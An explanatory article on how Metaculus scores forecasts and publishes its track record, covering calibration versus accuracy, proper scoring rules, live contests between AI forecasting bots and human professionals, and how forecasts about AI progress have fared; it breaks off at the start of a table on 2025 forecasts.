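# Published track records as a test of AI forecasting platforms

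## How Metaculus scores its forecasts and publishes the record

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform whose users assign probabilities to future events. It combines these probabilities into one forecast per question and, once the outcome is clear, scores both the users and the combined forecast. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded the site, which launched in 2016. In 2022, the year it became a public-benefit corporation, Metaculus (2022) announced its millionth prediction, across more than 6,000 questions. Users compete for leaderboard places, medals and some prize money. They state their probabilities directly, unlike in a prediction market, where people trade shares and the price stands in for a probability.

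AI is one of Metaculus's main subjects. One of the platform's most-cited questions is when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but Metaculus publishes a track-record page showing how its earlier forecasts turned out. Interpreting that page properly requires some knowledge of what goes into it.

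### From a question to a score

Metaculus questions include binary ones, which are answered Yes or No. One that was open in late 2026 asked whether Loudoun County, Virginia, would pause final approvals for new data centers and substations before December 16. On continuous questions, the answer is a number or a date, and the forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible values. One open at the same time asked for the highest score any model would have on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of AI benchmarks, on December 31.

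Any logged-in user can propose a question, though Metaculus staff launch many themselves. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. The most important part is the resolution criteria, which define in advance what will count as Yes. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and its administrators try to apply them as written even where the author clearly meant something else.

When a question opens, Metaculus hides the combined forecast for a while so that early forecasts do not anchor later ones. Users can revise their forecasts until the question closes, and each forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. The main aggregate, the Community Prediction, is a median of these standing forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It excludes bots by default. In Metaculus' example, three users at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a Community Prediction of 60%. The plain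 average would be 53%, and the lowest forecaster could drop to 1% without moving the median. When Metaculus listed the two open questions on its front page, the Loudoun question stood at 66% with 11 forecasters, and the benchmark question had 111 forecasters.

Metaculus used to have a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by their past performance and adjusted their forecasts for known biases. The platform deprecated it in November 2024, but older accounts of the record often include both aggregates.

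Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. For a few questions it considers especially important, the platform names a Resolution Council in advance, a person or panel who decides the outcome. Administrators sometimes reverse a resolution that later proves wrong. Once a question has resolved, Metaculus scores its forecasts and adds it to the record.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' current public account of its method, claims, based on the platform's track record, that the Community Prediction is calibrated. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about any particular question.

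Suppose 100 questions, of which 40 resolve Yes. Someone who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is someone who says 70% on fifty of the questions, 35 of which happen, and 10% on the other fifty, 5 of which happen. Only the latter has told anyone which events to expect. To see the difference in numbers one needs a measure of accuracy, and the usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

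Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to Yes, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The constant 40% forecast scores 0.24, and the forecasts of 70% and 10% score 0.15. A third forecaster who sorts the questions in the same way but says 90% and 30%, 20 points too high throughout, scores 0.19. That forecaster is badly calibrated but still more accurate than the one who always gives the base rate, the share of questions that resolved Yes.

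When questions are grouped by the stated probability, the Brier score exactly equals the uncertainty in the base rate (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), plus the squared calibration error (0.04 for the forecaster who is 20 points too high), minus the variance of the groups' outcome rates around the base rate (0.09 here). Of these three terms, a calibration chart shows only the calibration error.

The largest outside check on such platforms mainly concerns calibration. In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from Metaculus and three markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports approvingly that the stated probabilities closely matched how often the events occurred. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, adds that calibration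 appears early, while information is still scarce. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes in its opening sentence that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. The main result also pools all four platforms, though the study's abstract reports the same broad pattern across them.

### The scoring rules

Take five forecasts, of which only the first two events happen.

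| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | −1.20 | −74 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| Average | | 0.118 | −0.37 | +46 |

The Brier score is 0.118, and a single miss accounts for more than four fifths of it. For comparison, forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, and choosing probabilities at random scores 0.33, according to Metaculus's 2023 analysis *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. On these five questions, forecasting 40% each time would score 0.24.

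Squaring the gap may look arbitrary. The reason for it is that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, one on which forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, and the question were whether a fair die will come up six. The honest forecast, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. A forecaster who wants a good score has to exaggerate. With the Brier score this does not pay. If you believe the chance is q and say p, your expected score is

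q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and that is lowest when p equals q. The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the part no honesty or skill can remove. If the true chance of an event is between 30% and 70%, even a perfect forecaster should expect 0.21 or worse on it. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, since one set may just be harder.

Metaculus scores its users with a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This is ln(p) if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. A perfect forecast scores zero, and all others score below zero. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score, which can never exceed 1 on any question. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

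Since few people enjoy scores that are always negative, the platform rescales. The Baseline score compares a forecast with knowing nothing, which for a binary question means 50%. The formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

where p is now the probability given to the actual outcome. Perfection earns +100 and a coin-flip forecast earns 0. Because the site limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, the worst possible result is −897. The average over all resolved questions up to November 2023 was +13.

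The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the other users' probabilities for the outcome that occurred. If an event happens and you said 80% while three others said 60%, 50% and 40%, you get +48. All the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. This deals with the difficulty of comparing across question sets, since a hard question is hard for everybody, but it brings in a dependence on who else turned up. Until late 2023 the site mixed both comparisons into one currency, Metaculus points. In explaining the change, Metaculus conceded that it does not think a single perfect metric exists.

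For continuous questions, the log score depends only on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that came true, so a forecast that put nearly all its weight just beside the right answer can score as badly as one that put it far away. Many analysts prefer the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is in effect the Brier score applied to every possible threshold on the scale. It treats "will the answer fall below this threshold?" as a yes-or-no question, computes the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome for each threshold, and adds up the results. CRPS therefore penalizes near misses only lightly. The choice of score can change the ranking. On one set of continuous questions, the Community Prediction beat the Metaculus Prediction by CRPS (0.096 against 0.103, lower being better) but lost to it by log score (0.842 against 0.969, higher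 being better).

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want to maximise their expected score, and prizes can give them a different goal. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, objected that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few places, so a forecaster could gain by distorting probabilities to finish among them. Since March 2024, each entrant's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores. Squaring still slightly favours risk-taking, because it rewards variance as well as a high mean. But over many independent questions the squared mean grows much faster than the variance, which is why Metaculus can call the method "essentially proper" for large tournaments.

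### The track-record page and the moment of evaluation

Metaculus keeps a track-record page for each user and one for the platform as a whole. The platform's page has had filters by date and subject category, and a histogram of scores, since 2018, when *Track record improvements* announced them. Over the preceding six months, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score 33% lower than the Community Prediction's, but both did little better than chance on cryptocurrency, with scores above 0.24. The Metaculus Prediction's advantage had nearly disappeared for questions resolved in 2021, on which the two aggregates scored 0.107 and 0.108. By 2023 a reader could also choose the aggregate and the scoring rule, and could find individual failures on the plot. The Community Prediction's worst final forecast was on whether the crypto exchange FTX would default.

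The platform has since rewritten its site. *Less Noise, More Truth* cites the public record for calibration and gives some results against competitors, such as a 99.5th-percentile finish in the 2023 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. It gives no overall Brier score. The best-documented overall figures are still the two from March 2023.

A Metaculus forecast can change over time, so its score depends on when it is measured. Suppose a question stands at 40% for 90 days, jumps to 95% when news breaks, stays there for 10 days and resolves Yes. Measured at the end, its Brier score is 0.0025, close to perfect. Averaged over the 100 days, it is 0.324, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Both scores are correct, but a reader who visited the site on a random day would most likely have seen the 40% forecast.

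In 2023 the page let readers evaluate forecasts at resolution (the default), at closing, at a chosen interval before resolution, or over "all times". For questions resolved up to 13 March 2023, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of about 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 over "all times", which is over a third worse. The default is a defensible measure of the crowd's final forecasts but a poor guide to its accuracy on a question that still has years to run. A reader who used only the default score would have come away with too good an impression.

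Metaculus averages each user's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled closing, counting zero for any time after an early resolution. The zeros keep the scoring proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, though they can seem unfair to people who were right early. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired on the spot, and otherwise a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. The honest forecast that Alex will be fired this year is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If scoring stopped at resolution, honest forecasts would earn +36 on average, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would earn +68, because if Alex were fired this week, only the 99% forecast would count. With the zeros included, the honest forecasts earn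 +56 on average and the exaggerated ones +48.

The mix of questions also affects the headline figure. Metaculus bundles related questions into groups and scores each one separately. If a group lists ten rival candidates for one post, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each of them 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, which would look excellent on an ordinary set of yes-or-no questions. Recomputing the March 2023 record without question groups, and with forecasts sampled evenly over time, raises the score from 0.126 to 0.151. Removing the groups probably explains most of that increase. The category filter shows similar variation, with AI questions among the weaker ones.

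### What the record leaves out

Some questions are never scored. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain too unclear to settle it. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question's wording did not cover what happened or one of its assumptions did not hold. Before April 2023, when annulment became a separate category, administrators resolved both kinds of question as Ambiguous. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news-feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, and administrators resolved it as Ambiguous.

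Throwing out broken questions is fair to forecasters, who would otherwise gain or lose by an accident of wording. But it limits the record to questions that stayed meaningful until the end. Metaculus acknowledges that good questions are harder to write about the more distant future, so long-range questions are probably thrown out more often. The record also leaves out open questions, which include most of the long-range ones.

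Metaculus also selects the questions, edits the criteria, decides the outcomes, designs the scoring and publishes the results, and it has an obvious interest in those results looking good. Several things limit how much that interest could distort the record. The criteria are public before the outcome, every forecast is timestamped, outsiders have downloaded the data and recomputed the averages, and the rewritten site's code is open to inspection. This lets outsiders catch an arithmetical error or a flattering default setting fairly easily. Judgments are harder to audit because someone has to read the questions one at a time. These judgments include which proposals moderators rejected and whether an administrator was right to annul a question on which the crowd was doing badly.

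## Why resolved forecasts are demanded, and which records count

Even with those gaps, Metaculus shows more of its past accuracy than most people who make predictions about AI. One reason to ask forecasters for such a record is that anyone can say there is a 70% chance of AGI by 2035, and the number looks the same whether it took a year of work or a minute. A single outcome rarely exposes a bad forecast, since a person who said 70% can fairly reply that things with a 30% chance sometimes happen.

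Bad luck becomes a less plausible excuse as the number of forecasts grows. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of ten unrelated events, and seven of them happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation. If only 35 out of 50 such events happen, bad luck is no longer a reasonable explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than one time in a thousand.

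Metaculus argues in its *FAQ* that great forecasters often come from fields that have nothing to do with prediction. It cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose work found that combined forecasts could beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. His finding means that a job title cannot substitute for a score, but it does not make expertise useless, since it compares a pooled forecast with analysts on one kind of question. Metaculus concludes that scores from many forecasts, on different topics and over a long period, become an increasingly good measure of a forecaster. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the services of "Pro Forecasters", whom it recruits mainly from the users with the best records.

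Metaculus has also tried to hold people who never enter a tournament to account. Its experimental public-figure pages, whose stated aim is "public accountability", collect testable claims that politicians, journalists and business leaders make in the news. Each entry gives the claim's source and date and links to Metaculus questions, ideally including one that resolves by exactly the same criteria. The examples in Metaculus' post *Public Figure Predictions* include Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX's Starship would carry passengers around the moon in 2023, which did not happen, and Joe Biden's statement that he planned to run for re-election.

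Such a page makes a failed prediction harder to forget, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Neither of those claims came with a probability, so neither can be scored. Readers propose the entries, and they are more likely to remember a striking claim than a dull one. Biden ran and then withdrew, so it is unclear how to mark the prediction about him.

### Judging one person by past predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, applied the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he was publicly treating that outcome as virtually certain. Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

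Garfinkel based this on past predictions, two of which he considered fairly clear misses. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's third example was less settled. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a sudden leap to an AI that rewrites itself. Garfinkel took it as evidence against this view that progress since then had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. His other examples were arguments he thought Yudkowsky had overrated, and they count as errors only if one accepts Garfinkel's criticism.

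Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and wrote that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. After discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he should have explained how he chose the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists. He also conceded that his main claim, about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, lacked support. He stood by his view that the record suggests a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. A list of misses like this can refute the claim that someone has an outstanding record, but it doesn't give an error rate because nobody counted the successes.

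The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method itself. He replied that most people who couldn't be the subject of such a post have never made big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought the main reason to defer to a thinker like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliability are different things. He said the community he was writing for already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

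Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the probability someone assigns to AI catastrophe affects how much they should value preventing extinction from pandemics, since that work matters only if humanity survives AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% should value the work 10,000 times less than they otherwise would, while someone below 50% should cut its value by less than half. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's numbers unchanged. He would correct them for overconfidence and then base a share of his decisions on the corrected worldview. In his worked example of a funding choice, this changed the estimated value by only about a factor of two. Shah pointed out that the decision then depends on the size of that share, and a track record is one way to set it. He agreed that the quality of someone's past advice would be a better guide than the accuracy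 of their beliefs, but advice is very hard to evaluate, while people state many beliefs that others can check.

Ngo's defence works best for a thinker who publishes arguments, because readers can examine them. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts. Users may explain their forecasts in the comments, but the median itself has no reasoning to examine, so readers have to rely more on its track record.

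Ngo also worried that judging people by their records favours those who report a blend of everyone's opinions over those who give their own. The same can happen on a forecasting platform, where a user who copies the crowd will earn a respectable score without adding any information.

### What makes a record informative

Garfinkel's list and the public-figure pages fall short mainly because someone chose the entries afterwards. For example, a forecaster who says 90% on each of twenty coin flips and gets ten right has a Brier score of 0.41, far worse than always saying 50%. If the forecaster publishes only the ten successes, the score improves to 0.01. An informative record therefore has to include every forecast, with its probability and the date it was made.

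Some sets of questions are easier than others, so a score also needs a baseline, ideally the score of another forecaster who answered the same questions at the same time. Even then, luck can decide a comparison based on only a few questions. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions, and related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because one surprise can decide many of them at once.

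### Why backtests favour AI systems

AI forecasting systems are a current test of these standards. Typically, a language model searches the news, reasons about a question and gives a probability, often several times, and the system combines the answers. Developers could wait months for live questions to resolve, but a backtest is much quicker. They give the system questions that have already resolved and try to restrict it to what people knew at the time.

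The restriction is hard to enforce. The model's training data may include the outcome, and telling the model to ignore it does not reliably work. A news search limited to articles published before a certain date can return pages that are misdated or were updated later. The question itself can also hint at the outcome if someone wrote it because of what happened next.

Small leaks matter because the claimed advantages are small. In one backtest, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A system with no real advantage could gain that 0.003 if leaks revealed the answers to about 3% of the questions. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but one question can draw on many results, so the share of questions affected could be higher. They also tested the system live against market prices, but acknowledged that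 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

An earlier system, from Long Phan and colleagues, scored 0.0934 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, while the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Without a final recalibration step, which nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result.

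In May 2026 Metaculus still distrusted claims that AI had matched top human forecasters when those claims rested on backtests like these. One reason was the risk of leaks. Another was that humans had won every one of Metaculus's own live contests published by then.

### Live contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus began these contests in 2024 and now calls the series FutureEval. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked 99 of these questions, largely at random, for ten Pro Forecasters to answer as well. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' answers.

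To form a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros did not answer and took the top ten. If it had ranked them on the shared questions, it would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on exactly those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

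where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros say 80% and the bots 70%, the bots score −13 if the event happens and +41 if it does not. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
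| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (worked back from the p-value) |

In the second quarter of 2025 the Pros had their largest lead yet over the bots, and Metaculus saw no clear trend. An average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By the following spring the gap had almost closed. The bots were by then using newer models and better supporting software, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how the 2026 systems perform.

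*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a 0.26-point lead for the Pros over a selected team of bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Individual Pros also still did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

The difference in the summer contest was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, which is not the same as a 93.5% probability that they are equal. A high p-value can come from a small difference or a noisy test, and this test was fairly noisy. The score and p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the Pros were really 6 points better, a contest this noisy would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

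Evidence for equality has to rule out differences that matter. One way is to decide in advance how large a gap is negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval fits inside that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the spring contest would narrowly pass and the summer contest would fail. The spring contest is therefore better evidence that the teams are close, even though the summer score is closer to zero.

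### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, also uses live questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on topics such as economic statistics and armed conflicts. When the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was still in first place. Lightning Rod, a company with its own model in the ranking, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the median forecast scored 69.3 on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best AI systems were within that score's confidence interval, so "parity" again meant that the data could not separate them from the superforecasters.

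This comparison is weaker than FutureEval's in one important way. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions, and the ranking relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises this use of old human forecasts, among other things. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and benefits if they stay ahead of AI.

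The complaint about copying is also serious. On the market questions, ForecastBench shows AI systems the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, an analysis from August 2026, looked at 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that beat the price it was shown, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Much of the accuracy on these questions may therefore come from the market price, which is Ngo's worry. Copying cannot explain the scores on the database questions, which have no market price. However, those questions suit software that can process long series of figures, and they are not the kind on which people usually seek expert judgment.

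A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, raised the opposite objection in a comment. The benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the group's members. An AI system could therefore do worse than the median and still be better than a typical superforecaster.

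Humans and AI systems compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called this a statistical dead heat, given how much luck such contests involve. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, was more cautious and compared the Cup standings to "exhibition results", even though he works with Preseen.

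A place on the leaderboard also depends on how many questions the other entrants answered. A simple bot that Metaculus ran in the spring Cup ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. Against only the 54 humans who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it still ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

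## How forecasts about AI have scored

Most of the detailed figures on Metaculus's AI record come from a dispute in 2023. In March 2023, the analyst Vasco Grilo filtered the platform's track-record page by subject. Averaged over the whole time the questions were open, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so Grilo described the community's AI forecasts as close to random.

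Metaculus replied in May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, objecting that Grilo's figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. The platform files AI questions under several overlapping categories, and Metaculus pooled four of these to get 64 resolved binary questions and 88 continuous ones.

| Forecast | Brier score (64 binary questions) | CRPS (88 continuous questions) |
|---|---|---|
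| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus had the better case on the choice of categories. Grilo's category held fewer than 50 scored questions, and someone reading an AI forecast has no reason to care which category the platform put it in. Using the wider set also improved the Community Prediction's score but worsened the Metaculus Prediction's, from 0.168 to 0.182. The drawback of pooling is that the four categories also include questions about export bans, funding for AI companies and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus conceded that a good record across all of them does not guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question.

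Grilo's comparison of AI questions with the rest of the site also needs a correction, because question groups lower the overall score and the AI category had none. Excluding question groups narrows the gap, but AI was still clearly a weak subject, scoring 0.230 against 0.151 for the rest of the site.

Metaculus then ran a simulation to see how much luck affects a score over 64 questions. It treated the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true chance, drew random outcomes, scored them and repeated the process many times. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record is compatible with perfect calibration. But a perfectly calibrated crowd can still be near chance, because a crowd that gave every question the base rate would be perfectly calibrated too. Metaculus was therefore wrong to argue that if the data cannot rule out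 perfect calibration, nobody can conclude that the crowd is near chance.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about sample size. For a calibrated crowd, the standard error of an average Brier score over 64 independent questions can be as large as 0.03, which is the difference between Metaculus's figure and Grilo's.

The continuous questions give firmer evidence than the binary ones. The crowd's CRPS was 44% below the baseline, while its Brier score on binary questions was only 17% below. When Metaculus resampled the continuous questions, the crowd did as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time. But the baseline for these questions spreads probability evenly over each question's whole range, and extending a trend line would probably beat it. In the discussion that followed, Metaculus acknowledged that the crowd had been overconfident on the continuous questions where it did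 worst.

### A stricter baseline than 50%

Always forecasting 50% is a weak baseline on binary questions too, if most of them resolve No. A forecaster who gives every question the base rate p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p). At a base rate of 29% that is 0.206, slightly better than the crowd's 0.207. Such a rate is realistic for Metaculus as a whole, since Anthony Aguirre put the site's historical average at about 30% in a 2020 message that Dubrawski quotes.

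The AI questions seem to have had a higher rate. In Grilo's category, 36.5% of the binary questions resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232. The Community Prediction did no better than that, at 0.237, while the Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168. Metaculus didn't give the overall share of Yes outcomes for its own 64 questions, and whether the Community Prediction beat a base-rate forecast on them depends on that share. If 23 resolved Yes, about Grilo's rate, the base-rate forecast would have scored 0.230, worse than the Community Prediction. If only 18 did, it would have scored 0.202, which is better. The Community Prediction probably had some ability to pick out which AI events would happen, but these figures don't prove it.

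This comparison puts the crowd at a disadvantage in one respect, because nobody knows the base rate until the questions have resolved. In hzds (2018), *Which percentage of Metaculus questions resolving in Q1 2019 will resolve positively?*, a user asked forecasters to predict that rate. The crowd forecast 26%, and the actual rate was 17.5%. By Aguirre's rough count, the rate jumped to 54% between March and July 2020. Someone who forecast 30% on every question in those months would have had a Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

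Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, used Laplace's rule of succession to test a base rate that forecasters could have worked out at the time. The rule starts at 50% and moves toward the observed share of Yes answers as questions resolve. If s of the first n questions resolved Yes, it gives the next one a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so, so three out of ten leads to a forecast of 33%. On AI questions this method scored 0.248. A reader in 2023 who relied on past frequencies instead of the Community Prediction would have done worse.

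The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) page counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among the predictions that this annual review made from 2018 to 2024. A coin flip is too demanding a benchmark for this 53% hit rate, because most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The publisher points out that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well without informing readers.

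### Whether forecasters expected too much or too little

An average score does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, looked into this in 2021. Dillon took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 binary questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, the crowd expected about 17 to happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, a result that low would occur 2.5% of the time. But AI questions are not independent, and Dillon called the result weak evidence that the crowd was too optimistic about progress.

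The crowd's Brier score on this smaller and older set of questions was 0.203. A constant forecast of 27%, the share of the events that happened, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196.

On 16 numerical questions, the crowd's errors were evenly split between too high and too low, but its forecasts were much too confident. Only two answers fell within the middle 50% of its probability distribution, where about eight should have. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI's capabilities. On one question, nobody seemed to have attempted the task, and on another, cryptocurrency miners had driven up the price of graphics chips.

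A question about when something will happen resolves soon if the event comes early and stays open if it comes late, so looking only at resolved questions can make it look as though the crowd underestimated progress. Six of Dillon's seven resolved date questions had resolved earlier than the crowd expected. Dillon therefore counted the open questions as well. Of five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had. The record was also incomplete, since the person who wrote many overdue AI questions had promised to resolve up to 40 of them and, 18 months later, had not.

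*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a tournament that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. For each resolved question, Prieto checked where the true value fell in the Metaculus Prediction's probability distribution as it stood when the question closed. The forecasts had no bias overall, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

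Prieto doubted the conclusion that AI gets better at tests faster than it affects the world. The computing questions partly concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. There is more evidence from elsewhere that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. Progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was at the far upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated of the groups, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Participants in a 2022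 tournament on existential risk also underestimated benchmark progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Prieto's accuracy figures for AI questions look poor. The Metaculus Prediction's log score averaged 0.701, against 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly scores zero. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved. On a typical Metaculus question, forecasters can keep updating until much closer to resolution. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. Forecasts by top Metaculus users and AI safety experts on an earlier set of 11 continuous AI questions averaged 1.766, so forecasts about AI do not always score low.

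Mühlbacher also defended the finding that only about 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two times in three. An even spread gives each of the 11 possible totals a 9.1% chance, while a perfect forecast gives less to rarer totals such as 2, 3 and 12, so it does worse when one of those comes up.

Within the tournament, Prieto found no detectable loss of accuracy as the time between closing and resolution grew. This is only weak evidence against Mühlbacher's objection, which assumes that a longer wait makes forecasts worse. The comparison was mainly between waits of under a year and about two years, and a sample of 69 questions could easily be too small to detect a moderate effect.

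### Forecasts for 2025

The best-documented scores for Metaculus on AI questions date from 2023, so the newer evidence comes from other forecasters. In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey about what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of 421 people. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and their views were unusual. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

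| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
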